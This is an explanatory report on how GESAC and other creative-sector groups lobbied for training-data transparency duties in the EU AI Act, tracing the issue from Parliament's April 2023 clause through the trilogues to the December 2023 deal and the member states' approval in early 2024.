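# GESAC's lobbying for disclosure of AI training data in the EU AI Act

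## GESAC, EU copyright law and Parliament's first draft (to June 2023)

GESAC, the European Grouping of Societies of Authors and Composers, is a Brussels association that represents composers, songwriters, visual artists, screenwriters and other authors through the organisations that license their works. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, GESAC and other creative-industry groups pressed for a requirement that AI developers disclose their training data. Article 53 of the final law requires developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT) to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

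The disclosure rule began as a single clause in the European Parliament's version of the Act, which a small group of members drafted in a hurry in April 2023. GESAC's share of the credit for the rule depends on who wrote that clause, when they wrote it, and what rights authors already had under copyright law.

### Authors' societies and their Brussels association

An authors' society negotiates on behalf of songwriters, who cannot each negotiate with every radio station, bar and streaming service that plays their songs. Songwriters entrust rights to the society, which grants licences to users, collects the fees and pays them out in proportion to the use of each work. According to GESAC's *The changing role of authors’ societies in an ever-changing world* (2021), the societies are not-for-profit bodies that creators found and run themselves, and GESAC's members collected €5.7 billion in royalties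 in 2019.

GEMA, the German music society, had an income of €1,332 million in 2024, according to its *Annual Report with Transparency Report 2024*. About €502 million came through the field service that licenses music in venues and at events, €310 million from online services and €308 million from broadcasting. Costs were €199 million, or 14.9% of income, which left €1,133 million to distribute. This income depends on users needing a licence, so an exception that allows copying for AI training without permission threatens the societies' business as well as their members' control over their works.

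Jean-Loup Tournier, then head of the French society SACEM, founded GESAC with ten other societies in December 1990. The European Commission had just begun to harmonise copyright across the single market, and the societies wanted a common body to follow the legislation. According to GESAC's *Who we are*, it now has 32 member societies, which together represent more than one million creators and rightholders.

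GESAC's declared resources are modest. LobbyFacts, a website that republishes entries from the EU's public Transparency Register, where lobbying organisations report their budgets and staff, lists lobbying costs of €600,000 to €699,999 for 2023 and three lobbyists filling 2.25 full-time posts (*Groupement Européen des Sociétés d'Auteurs et Compositeurs*, 2024). GESAC's member societies also lobby on their own budgets. SACEM declared €100,000 to €199,999 in the EU register for 2022 (LobbyFacts, *Société des Auteurs, Compositeurs et Editeurs de Musique*), and GEMA declared €610,001 to €620,000 for 2023 in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2024). These sums cover different years and different capitals, so a total would mean little, but they suggest that GESAC's network could spend more than GESAC's own entry shows.

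The register is a poor guide to what GESAC did on AI. LobbyFacts lists 49 meetings between GESAC and senior Commission figures since November 2014, a few apparently duplicates. The latest took place in February 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and concerned music streaming and buy-out contracts, under which composers give up future royalties for a single payment. But the list leaves out meetings with lower-ranking officials and members of Parliament. It also omits a 2023 meeting with Commissioner Mariya Gabriel's cabinet that GESAC's annual report for 2023 mentions (GESAC, 2024).

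AI was a new subject for the association. The contents page of GESAC's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) lists streaming, buy-outs and the transposition of the 2019 copyright directives as the main policy work, and has no entry for AI. When GESAC brought authors to Brussels on 23 May 2023 to meet members of Parliament, the event was still about streaming and buy-outs.

### The text-and-data-mining exception and its opt-out

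The EU already had a rule that bore on AI training, although its drafters had not had ChatGPT in mind. The 2019 Copyright Directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to produce information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, set out how they apply to AI in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a post of 9 May 2023. For a commercial developer the steps are these:

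1. Training a model involves copying works into a dataset, and copying normally requires the rightholder's permission.
2. Article 4 of the directive lifts that requirement for text and data mining, provided the developer has lawful access to the works. Companies can rely on it as well as researchers.
3. A rightholder can reserve the right to mine a work. For material on the open web the reservation can take a machine-readable form, for instance in a file's metadata or a website's terms and conditions.
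4. A reserved work falls outside the exception, and a developer who still wants to use it needs a licence. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions doing scientific research may mine it anyway, because Article 3 gives them a separate exception with no opt-out.

Rightholders disagreed with much of this. The Society of Audiovisual Authors' *The EU Parliament adopts AI Act report, challenges for creators remain* (2023) argued that the exceptions were not designed for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, music or video). It called the opt-out "impracticable" and said Article 4 would fail the "three-step test". That test, which comes from international treaties, limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the rightholder. In its March 2026 resolution *Copyright and generative artificial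 intelligence*, the European Parliament found that the directive's application to AI training "remains ambiguous".

Those who accepted the opt-out disagreed about whom it would help. Quintais cites Paul Keller, who thought it could strengthen rightholders' bargaining position and lead to paid licences. Quintais also cites Katharine Trendacosta and Cory Doctorow, who expected dominant companies to make artists sign away their training rights for little money.

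An opt-out is hard to enforce when the training data is secret. If a company trains an image model on the pictures of an illustrator who has reserved her rights, it needs a licence and she may have a claim. But she usually cannot tell from outside whether the dataset includes her pictures. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was unusual because its developer had used a public dataset, LAION-5B. Artists could search it for their work with a tool called Have I Been Trained, and by late April 2023 the tool's makers had reported that more than a billion pieces of artwork had been removed from the training set for the next version of Stable Diffusion. Artists could not find their work or have it removed in this way when a developer kept its dataset secret.

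Disclosure could therefore serve two purposes. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and is not allied with the rightholder lobby, wanted creators to know when their works were used so that they could decide whether to opt out. It called for a "reasonable and proportional" transparency duty in a policy paper of April 2023. A society that licenses works is more interested in finding out who has already used them without permission. Disclosure helps to show whether developers respected opt-outs if the Article 4 exception covers AI training, and who should have bought a licence if it does not. GESAC could therefore ask for transparency without first winning the argument about the exception.

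### The trilogue and the AI Act's calendar

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on one text. They usually do this in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between the three institutions. Parliament and the Council each settle a position first, which becomes their negotiators' mandate. Officials then go through the proposal in technical meetings and leave the contested points to political meetings. When the Council's rotating presidency wants to depart from its mandate, it asks the Permanent Representatives Committee, made up of the governments' ambassadors, for a revised one.

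The working document is a table with a column for each institution's text and another for a possible compromise. One row in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note of 17 October, covers companies' tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions. The Council wanted to allow these tests for up to twelve months, and the columns for the Commission and Parliament were blank. The presidency's compromise was six months, with a possible extension of six more. A clause that only one institution proposes can thus get into the law, usually with changes.

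The same note gives most of the calendar, and the tally of Parliament's vote comes from European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council unanimously adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions; the first trilogue follows the same day |
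| 18 July 2023 | Second trilogue |
| 2–3 October 2023 | Third trilogue |
| 24 October 2023 | Fourth trilogue |
| From 6 December 2023 | Fifth trilogue |

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position contained a rule on copyright in training data. OpenAI had released ChatGPT days before the Council settled its text. Parliament took its position last, so it was the only one of the three that could respond to the new systems before the trilogues opened.

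### Eleven days in April

At first Parliament also seemed unlikely to respond. In February 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members in charge of the file, told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in any depth. Two months later he co-wrote the disclosure rule. *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, a Reuters report by Coulter and Mukherjee, gives the fullest account of the change, based on interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks.

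On 17 April, according to four people present, Tudorache and his co-rapporteur Brando Benifei proposed requiring companies with generative AI systems to disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. The proposal won cross-party support. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted to go further and make companies ask rightholders for permission before using their works, but his colleagues rejected that as too restrictive for a young industry. Tech Monitor described disclosure as a compromise between ignoring copyright and banning protected works from training. The group settled the details over the following week, and on 27 April the political groups reached an overall deal, which Euractiv reported in *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

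The Finnish law firm Turre's *The EU jeopardises copyright system in an artificial intelligence hysteria* attributed the clause partly to "strong lobbying efforts" by rightholder organisations and partly to a degree of panic about AI, but this is an inference from the text. The best-known public appeal of those weeks, the Authors' Rights Initiative's *Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023), came on 19 April, two days after Tudorache and Benifei had made their proposal, so it could not have prompted it. In the letter, German authors and performers demanded stronger rules. Reuters' *German authors, performers call for tougher ChatGPT rules amid copyright concerns* (2023) reported that 42 associations and unions with more than 140,000 members were behind it. The letter may well have helped to keep the clause in the draft during the following week of bargaining.

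There is even less evidence of influence by GESAC in particular. Coulter and Mukherjee trace the lawmakers' change of mind to the sudden popularity of ChatGPT, to calls for regulation from the EU's industry commissioner Thierry Breton and others, and to an open letter on the dangers of AI from an organisation backed by Elon Musk. They do not mention any authors' society. GESAC's report for 2023 similarly attributes Parliament's decision to cover generative AI to the spread of services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. The joint events on AI that it describes date from the autumn. GESAC's staff were meeting members of Parliament throughout the year, so they may have had some influence in private before 17 April, but no public document shows this.

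### Article 28b(4)(c) and its critics

The draft that leaked after the April deal required only "a summary" of the use of protected training data. By 11 May, when the two lead committees voted, this had become a "sufficiently detailed summary", according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models* (Wodecki, 2023) reports that the committees approved the draft by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament kept the new wording on 14 June.

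The clause is point (c) of Article 28b(4) in the text that the European Parliament adopted. It applied to providers of "foundation models" used in systems that generate content, and to anyone who adapted such a model for that purpose. "Foundation models" was the 2023 term for what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Free and open-source models were not exempt. Without prejudice to copyright legislation, these providers had to "document and make publicly available" a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of ...". Two neighbouring points required them to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system and to build in safeguards against unlawful output.

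The clause required less than the news coverage implied. Coulter and Mukherjee wrote that companies would have to disclose "any copyrighted material" in their training data, which sounds like a list of works. The clause required only a summary, and it did not specify how much detail would be sufficient or for what purpose.

Before the committees voted, the academic Quintais criticised the leaked version, arguing that the duty was "impossible to comply with" if it required an itemised list of most protected works and their owners. A provider cannot reliably sort protected from unprotected material. Copyright arises without registration, so there is no register to check, and the threshold of originality is low enough that many ordinary texts and photographs qualify. Ownership can differ from country to country, and the data identifying owners is often missing or wrong. Quintais also complained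 that lawmakers had added the rule too late for any assessment of its impact. He suggested giving rightholders access to datasets so that they could opt out, and changing the duty to one of good faith or best efforts.

The words "sufficiently detailed" did not meet this objection, since a provider still had to know which data was protected before summarising its use. Paul Keller later made the same point in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts*, calling the distinction "unworkable" and welcoming its absence from the final Act. The principle of disclosure had wider support than the draft's wording. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free licences, worried about the burden on open-source developers, but its *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023) generally backed more transparency about training data.

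GESAC responded on the day of the committee vote with a press release, *AI Act* (2023). Its general manager, Véronique Desbrosses, called transparency key for the public, who should understand how AI generates content, and for creators, who should be able "to see if their protected works are used without authorisation". She acknowledged that AI tools could help authors, but said that scraping their works without consent or payment to create a parallel market of "humanless content" would be devastating. She asked for a "clear and effective obligation" in the final law.

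The release's headline welcomed a vote for requiring generative AI systems "to respect copyright", which overstated what the text did. Parliament had left the existing copyright rules unchanged and added a duty to publish a summary. It had rejected Voss's permission rule, and Article 28b did not oblige developers to obtain consent or pay for training data. Desbrosses raised consent and payment on 11 May but did not yet ask for either to be included in the Act. The joint letter of 19 July 2023 came after the trilogues had begun. GESAC later said that Parliament's clause "provided a hook" for those talks.

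## What GESAC and its allies asked for, and the objections (July to November 2023)

GESAC and eleven trade associations published their joint letter on 19 July 2023, the day after the second trilogue. GESAC's *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems* contains the text, and IFPI's *European creators and right holders call for meaningful transparency obligations* (2023) contains both the text and its date. The other signatories represented publishers of books, newspapers, magazines, journals and music, as well as record companies, film and television producers and picture agencies. GESAC was the only association of authors' societies to sign.

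### The demands of the joint letter

The twelve organisations called Parliament's clause "a first step in the right direction", but they described it generously. In their account, AI providers would have to record their training data and make it available in enough detail for rightholders to identify and enforce their rights. The clause required only a public summary, and it mentioned neither rightholders nor enforcement. The organisations wanted the final law to go a good deal further:

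- Developers and deployers of AI systems should keep detailed records of the protected works they use and of the basis on which they accessed them.
- They should make this information available to rightholders.
- The records should go back to the start of development.
- The duty should cover every system that is available in the EU or whose output people use there, wherever the training took place.
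- If a developer fails to keep detailed records, the law should presume that it used "the data in question".

In a dispute, these measures would mainly help with proof. Suppose a composer suspects that a company has trained a music generator on her songs. According to Dreyfus's *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026), a claimant must in principle identify the work, establish her rights in it and show that the defendant copied or exploited it. Her society can document the songs and the rights from its own files, but any copying took place on the company's servers, and she may have no evidence of it.

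She could get the evidence from records that the company had to share with her. How the company got access to the works matters as much as which works it used, because the text-and-data-mining exception covers only works that the developer had lawful access to. A company that had to record where it got each song, and on what terms, would commit itself to a legal position before anyone sued. If it listed a pirate site as a source, it would weaken its claim to the exception.

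The demand for records from the start of development covers the stage when most copying happens. A developer may collect a dataset years before releasing a model, and may use the same dataset for several models. If the records began with the finished model, a composer could not trace the earlier copies.

Covering models trained abroad would address a different gap. Copyright is territorial, so a company could train a model in a country with looser rules and then offer it in Europe, which the signatories called "AI laundering". If companies had to keep records, the composer could learn that her work had been copied abroad and use that knowledge in a claim there or in negotiations over a licence. The duty would not in itself make the foreign copying unlawful under European law.

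The presumption was the only demand that came with a penalty. Without it, a developer that keeps no records may be safer in court than one that keeps good ones, because the claimant cannot prove the use. A composer relying on the presumption would have to show that the work was hers and that the records were missing. She could still lose, since the company could argue that the exception permitted the use because nobody had opted out. The letter left open whether a developer could rebut the presumption with other evidence. If not, a developer might be held liable for songs it had never copied.

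Legislators continued to pursue the idea after the negotiations ended. France's Senate adopted a bill for such a presumption on 8 April 2026. According to the Senate's summary, the bill is meant to restore equality of arms in litigation and encourage the two sides to negotiate. The European Parliament asked the Commission in March 2026 to propose a rebuttable version. COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) calls this "more proportionate" than the irrebuttable presumption in the first draft of that resolution.

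The twelve organisations wanted AI systems to comply with the "existing EU copyright framework" and to obtain "appropriate" authorisations, but they did not say when existing law requires one. They did not mention the text-and-data-mining exception or ask for the Act to include a right to payment. Complete Music Update's *Music industry organisations call on EU institutions to back transparency obligations* (2023) explains that disclosure could help the industry develop licensing as well as identify infringements.

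### Authors, performers and the book trade

Other organisations discussed the exception more openly. On 17 July, two days before the joint letter, a coalition of authors' and performers' bodies asked lawmakers to urgently clarify its scope. In the passages that Hasbrouck (2023) quotes in *Authors’, Performers’ And Other Creative Workers’ Organisations Joint Statement On Artificial Intelligence*, the coalition argued that AI developers' use of the exception failed the three-step test. It also said that creators could not use the opt-out in practice, because they could not see which works the developers had used and had trouble finding out how to object.

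The European Writers' Council (2023), a federation of 49 writers' and translators' organisations, went further a week later, arguing that the exception did not cover generative AI at all and that developers had therefore needed licences from the beginning. It also wanted the exception reformed. Until then, it wanted developers to establish whether they had a legal right to use any work that did not state whether mining was allowed, which would have reversed the default in Article 4.

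The writers also wanted the AI Act to require "proof of legitimate use", and called for the immediate shutdown of existing models "if based on theft". Since they believed that existing language and image generators were based on theft, the shutdown could have removed most of the leading products from the market. The joint letter contained no similar demands. The writers had sent their own amendments to Parliament's negotiators on 18 July, while the larger coalition was preparing its letter.

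CIAM's *Joint Statement on AI and Draft AI Act* (2023) focused mainly on consent. Thirteen organisations of writers, translators, journalists, composers, directors, actors, musicians and voice artists issued it on 26 September. They wanted creators to be able to grant or refuse permission for developers' current and planned uses of their works, and to negotiate the scope, length and price of those uses. A record of what a company has already copied comes too late for this. The organisations also wanted disclosure to cover personal data, which matters to a voice actor whose voice a developer might clone. They argued that lawmakers had permitted data mining for research and trend analysis, and that the law had to reflect its new use in generating content.

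Authors' societies had their own reasons to dislike the exception. In *Global Creators and Performers Demand Creative Rights in AI Proliferation* (20 July 2023), CISAC, the world federation of authors' societies, and its allies asked governments to avoid mining exceptions without an effective opt-out. They said creators should be able to authorise or prohibit the use of their works and receive compensation. GESAC was not among the signatories, but the German society GEMA put the letter on its website. GESAC may therefore have left the exception out of its own joint letter to keep a broad coalition together, and the omission does not show that authors' societies were content with the law.

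Rightholders agreed more about Parliament's "sufficiently detailed summary", which many thought too vague. The European Writers' Council's *EWC joins IFRRO statement on the AI Act proposal* (2023) reports that IFRRO, the international federation of societies that license text and images, warned that the phrase could open "significant loopholes". IFRRO wanted to know which works a developer had used, where it had collected them and for what purpose. On 29 September the Society of Audiovisual Authors called for a comprehensive and up-to-date list of works in *EU legislators* (2023). The society had criticised the copyright rules in June, but it still wanted the AI Act to leave them alone.

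In October, Schroeder, Konteas and van Wijk (2023), writing on behalf of journalists and of newspaper and magazine publishers, proposed in *Putting an end to AI black boxes, unmitigated harms and unfair exploitation* that AI systems should "automatically record" everything fed into them. With a complete log, developers would not have to decide which items copyright protects, which was the main practical difficulty with Parliament's clause. The three signatories called automatic recording feasible and not unduly burdensome, but they did not estimate its cost.

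Publishers and booksellers joined the writers on 18 October in a statement, the European Writers' Council's *EIBF, FEP, EWC* (2023). They accused AI developers of "data-laundering" and of using millions of books illegally. They asked for less than the writers had in July, only that rightholders be able to find out whether a developer had used their work. Disclosure was evidently easier for the book trade to agree on than closing existing models. The Federation of European Publishers, one of the three signatories, had also signed GESAC's joint letter.

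### The Presidency's note and GESAC's response

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023. Its note of 17 October to the national ambassadors showed that it was prepared to accept a copyright rule, although the Council's position of December 2022 had contained none. The note in which the Council of the European Union set out possible compromises on foundation models includes a short passage on copyright with these proposals:

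- Providers should demonstrate that they have taken "adequate measures" to train their models in compliance with EU copyright law, and in particular to respect the opt-out.
- They should publish a sufficiently detailed summary of "the content used for training" and information about their copyright policies.
- The planned AI Office should provide a template so that all providers apply the duty in the same way.

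The presidency had dropped Parliament's limitation to data "protected under copyright law", so a provider would no longer have to separate protected from unprotected material before writing its summary. The passage also included the duty's purpose, enforcing copyright, which Parliament's clause had left out.

The presidency sided against the writers on the exception. It assumed that rightholders could opt out of the use of their content to train foundation models, which implies that Article 4 covers such training. The passage also left out much of what GESAC's coalition had requested in July, including a duty to keep records of individual works, a right for rightholders to obtain information and a presumption of use. The presidency wanted the governments' early reactions before the fourth trilogue on 24 October, and officials would write the legislative text afterwards.

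GESAC (2023) welcomed the note three days later. It praised the presidency for recognising the need for "dedicated record keeping and transparency obligations", although the copyright passage did not mention records. It also quoted the duty to respect the opt-out approvingly, and did not object to the assumption that the exception applies to AI training. GESAC's public position was therefore closer to the presidency's than to that of the European Writers' Council.

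GESAC then asked that all services, wherever they were based and wherever their models were trained, give rightholders who request it the information "that would allow identification of protected works". The presidency had not offered this. A society could ask about particular songs and get an answer, whereas a public summary gives everyone the same general description of a dataset. GESAC did not repeat the demand for a presumption of use, and it now asked for disclosure on request, whereas the request in the July letter was simply for records to be made available. It also said that authors' societies were willing to license AI services, but that creators' existing rights would be impossible to implement without transparency.

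Negotiators made progress at the fourth trilogue but did not reach an agreement. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported that they would meet again on 6 December, so opponents of the copyright duties had six more weeks to make their case.

### The industry's objections

In November, Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, made the most detailed case for keeping copyright provisions out of the AI Act. It represents more than 2,200 companies, including almost all the large global ones. It argued first that the Act sets safety conditions for bringing products to market, and that using protected works in training does not make a product unsafe. If copyright law needed new rules, lawmakers should write them separately and assess their effects first. Like Quintais in May, Bitkom complained that nobody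 had assessed the effects of the proposed provisions.

The complaint that there had been no impact assessment was fair, and rightholders had no real answer to it. The argument about product safety was weaker. Schroeder, Konteas and van Wijk had pointed out that transparency would not change the copyright rules but would help rightholders use them. And Parliament had already added duties on foundation models that went beyond conventional product safety, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

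Bitkom's strongest argument was that a duty to report on protected works would shift the task of identifying them to developers, who know least about who owns what. Like Quintais, it held that developers cannot sort protected from unprotected training data, but it thought the 2019 directive had dealt with this problem sensibly. Rightholders know what they own, so the law lets them mark it, and developers only have to obey the marks. The means already existed in robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells automated crawlers which pages they may visit.

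This was a good objection to Parliament's clause but a weaker one to the presidency's version, which no longer required providers to identify the protected material. The objection also depended on the opt-out working. A songwriter can control robots.txt only on her own site, and her lyrics may appear on hundreds of others. COMMUNIA, which supported the exception, had already acknowledged that such a protocol had "significant limitations" for AI training. The European Writers' Council said that the book sector had no functioning opt-out notices.

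Bitkom also warned that disclosure could expose trade secrets. This objection was stronger against the presidency's version, because competitors could learn more from a summary of all training content than from a summary of the protected part. According to Bitkom, the German government recognised the risk too. It favoured transparency about copyright and training data if the duties were proportionate and technically feasible and respected security and legitimate confidentiality interests.

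Bitkom doubted that the AI Office would have the staff or expertise to write a template that could keep up with changing training methods. Instead of the summary, it proposed that providers publish a "clear and easily comprehensible report" for each foundation model on its compliance with Article 4, with an explicit exemption for trade secrets. An illustrator could learn from such a report which opt-out signals a company says it honours, but she could not verify this by checking whether her pictures were in the dataset. GESAC's members would have learned little about which companies to approach about licences.

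Other groups made similar arguments. On 27 November DOT Europe and five other technology associations said that the copyright duties were "out of place" in the Act and that the existing opt-out was a sufficient remedy. On 5 December the European Alliance for Research Excellence's *European researchers and innovators call for European Institutions to reconsider copyright obligations* (2023) called for leaving copyright obligations out of the Act altogether. The alliance included research libraries, which gave the objection support beyond the technology industry, but it also included BSA, a software association that had signed the November statement.

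### Proportionate transparency and the records developers already keep

Creative Commons and COMMUNIA supported the plan's aim but objected to parts of it. They published their joint position on 23 October, the day before the trilogue, in Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023). COMMUNIA's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023) names Wikimedia Europe as a partner. The organisations favoured openness about all training data, because the public has reasons unrelated to copyright to want it. They wanted to keep the mining exceptions, and asked for lighter duties on small companies, non-commercial developers and open-source models, because heavy duties might leave AI development to a few large firms. They welcomed the publication of copyright policies but rejected an item-by-item list as impractical.

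The datasets are large, and developers also lack much of the information they would have to disclose. COMMUNIA had explained soon after the trilogues opened that for most protected works, no information is available on the author, the owner or even the title. It put part of the responsibility on rightholders and their representatives, who would have to publish this information and attach it to the works before anyone could expect developers to report it. COMMUNIA still supported transparency despite this gap, and it singled out OpenAI as a company that lawmakers should force to document its training data.

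In comments published on 7 November, after the fourth trilogue, COMMUNIA proposed replacing the "sufficiently detailed summary" with a detailed explanation of the developer's copyright compliance policy. This would include a list of the websites and other sources the developer had taken data from, and a list of the machine-readable opt-out methods it had respected. An illustrator who found her website on the first list but not her opt-out method on the second would have reason to suspect that the developer had ignored her opt-out.

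A list of websites is less useful to an authors' society. It might show that a developer had copied a large lyrics site, but the society still wouldn't know which of its members' songs were in the training data after filtering. COMMUNIA considered detail about individual songs unnecessary because it wanted to check compliance with opt-outs and lawful access. GESAC wanted information that could support licences and claims for particular works, so the two could agree that transparency was valuable but disagree about how much the law should require.

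GESAC answered the objection that disclosure was impractical by saying that AI services already recorded their training input "for their own purposes". The book-trade organisations had also said that disclosure would rely on data that developers "already collect and organise". Neither offered evidence, but some came from the AI industry. In a statement of 24 October, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the European AI Forum and three companies, including the German developer Aleph Alpha, complained that the presidency's plan would add bureaucracy and had not settled how to protect business secrets. Yet they proposed that every developer of a foundation model should document what data it had collected and how. They probably would not have proposed this if they had thought developers could not do it.

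But a company that has recorded the address of every page it copied from the web may still not know that one of them contains a particular songwriter's lyrics. GESAC's reply therefore left most of COMMUNIA's point about missing information unanswered. Disclosure on request could help, because the society would supply titles and authors' names from its own files and the developer would search for them. It could also reduce the threat to trade secrets, although a society that represents millions of songs might learn a lot about a music dataset by asking about all of them. GESAC did not explain who would pay for the searches or what would happen if a developer refused to answer.

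## The November deadlock, the December deal and the text of Article 53 (November 2023 to July 2024)

The talks on foundation models broke down in the second week of November 2023. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), some delegates at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group on 9 November opposed any rules for these models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The European Writers' Council's *Urgent* (2023) reports that the objecting governments, including France and Germany, argued that such rules would put European companies at a disadvantage against American and Chinese ones. The copyright duties were part of the rules for foundation models and would disappear with them, although the governments' argument had little to do with copyright.

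### The plan for a code of conduct

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing an alternative. They argued that the risks of AI come from its uses, so the Act should regulate applications and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation". Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) describes the main instrument, a "model card" in which developers would explain how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. Developers would also publish the model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. A European body would oversee the system, but companies would face no sanctions at first, and later only for repeated breaches of the code.

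Under this plan the Act would have contained no duty to publish a summary of training data. The reported contents of a model card include neither training data nor copyright, and the cards would have followed "best practices within the developers community". Those practices offered authors little because, as Keller pointed out in December, large commercial developers had been very reluctant to describe their training data. He cited the release information for OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemini. Copyright law would still have applied, but the Act would not have helped an illustrator find out whether a developer had ignored her opt-out.

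Parliament wanted the rules in the Act itself. Its co-rapporteur Brando Benifei said on 15 November that leaving them to a future AI body and later implementing acts might unblock the talks, but that delegating was "not the desired scenario".

### The creative sector's protests

The European Writers' Council protested in a letter on 14 November, before the three governments had circulated their paper. It accused the objecting countries of breaking a consensus reached at the fourth trilogue and asked them not to sacrifice authors' rights to the commercial interests of AI start-ups. Only the council's board signed the letter.

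On 23 November about fifteen organisations of journalists, translators, scriptwriters, songwriters and other creators followed with a statement. Their main demand, according to Mangin's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*, was that companies deploying AI systems should have to prove that the training complied with the law. In the full text, published in CIAM's *Europe’s creative community urges EU policymakers to put transparency back*, they supported the efforts of Parliament and the Spanish presidency and criticised "light touch self-regulation". They also asked that the Act not mention Article 4 of the 2019 directive, because they argued that the opt-out mechanism had not yet been shown to be legitimate and effective for AI.

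GESAC had taken a different position on that last point a month earlier, when it quoted the presidency's reference to the opt-out with approval. Neither Mangin nor Complete Music Update's *Creator groups call for EU AI Act to retain strong transparency obligations* (2023) lists GESAC among the signatories. Complete Music Update describes the signatories as groups representing individual creators, such as the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance. That description would exclude GESAC, which is an association of licensing societies.

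CISAC addressed the objecting governments more directly. In *Statement on the EU AI Regulation by Björn Ulvaeus, President of CISAC*, the ABBA songwriter appealed to the countries with the "strongest and proudest cultural traditions", a phrase that seems aimed at France and Italy. A letter from CISAC's president and vice-presidents added that record-keeping could not count as an excessive burden. The Norwegian society TONO dates the statement to 30 November, but Complete Music Update's *CISAC President Björn Ulvaeus calls on EU to keep clear transparency obligations* (2023) dates the appeal to 1 December, the Friday before the final trilogue.

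GESAC therefore does not appear to have signed any of these texts, and the public protest of those weeks came from other organisations. However, *AI Act definitive text endorsed by EU Member States* (Banks, 2024), an account published by the Irish music society IMRO, lists GESAC among the rightholder bodies that had serious concerns about the three governments' position.

On 23 November, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) and other technology industry associations also sent a letter, making much the same case as Bitkom for relying on existing copyright law.

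### The presidency's text of 28 November

Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that negotiators met again on 27 November and made no progress on foundation models. The next day the presidency sent the national ambassadors a complete legal text for what it now called general-purpose AI models. This note from the Council of the European Union contains both copyright duties in almost their final wording. Providers would have to adopt a policy to respect EU copyright law, and opt-outs in particular, and publish a summary of their training content using a template from the AI Office.

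The three governments had proposed a code in place of duties. The presidency's text also included codes, but made following one a way for a provider to show that it had met its duties. A provider that didn't follow a code had to show compliance by other means. The codes would also cover how detailed the summary should be.

This version, however, gave authors less than the October note, which had proposed that providers demonstrate "adequate measures" to train their models lawfully and publish information about their copyright policies. The covering pages of the November note still mentioned both ideas, but the article itself required only that a policy exist. Unless companies published their policies, an illustrator could not check which opt-out signals they had promised to obey.

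The ambassadors gave the presidency a revised mandate in two meetings, on 29 November and 1 December. The fifth trilogue opened on 6 December and ended two days later with agreement on the whole Act, after some 38 hours of negotiation. The deal kept the binding duties, but it partly met the three governments' wish for a start without sanctions by ruling out fines on providers of general-purpose models during the first year the rules apply.

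### GESAC's cautious welcome and France's conditions

GESAC's *EU policymakers reach agreement on the AI Act* (2023), a press release of 11 December, welcomed "minimum transparency obligations" but called for caution, since officials still had to finish the wording and the AI Office had to work out the practical arrangements. GESAC wanted the result to be a "concrete obligation of result", a legal term for a duty to achieve an outcome rather than just make an effort. The release did not repeat the demands for detailed records, disclosure on request or a presumption of use. Complete Music Update's *Music industry cautiously welcomes outcome of last week's EU AI Act talks* (2023) reported that other music organisations were just as cautious.

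The governments still had to approve the agreement, and France held out the longest, this time partly over copyright. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) names the copyright transparency rule, which France considered too broad, as one of France's two remaining objections. According to a newsletter on cur.at, the French economy ministry was critical of the deal, while the culture ministry opposed that position out of concern for rightholders.

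The creative sector was now lobbying governments more than Parliament. On 24 January 2024 Ulvaeus met the prime minister of Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency, and urged him to secure proper transparency rules, as GEMA's *CISAC President Ulvaeus meets Belgian Prime Minister* (2024) reports. In Germany the Copyright Initiative (2024), together with press, publishing, film and music associations and several collecting societies, asked the government to approve the text without further restrictions at creators' expense. The government announced its support on 30 January.

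GESAC joined the public campaign on 1 February, the day before the ambassadors were due to decide. IFPI's *EU AI Act Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024) was issued on behalf of "over two hundred organisations", but the list in CEPIC's *EU AI Act Statement* (2024) names 106, including GESAC in tenth place. The signatories asked governments to approve the Act, but described its duties on general-purpose models as "light-touch" and "a minimum basis". The text left out most of what GESAC's coalition had wanted in July, but they defended it because the alternative was to reopen it.

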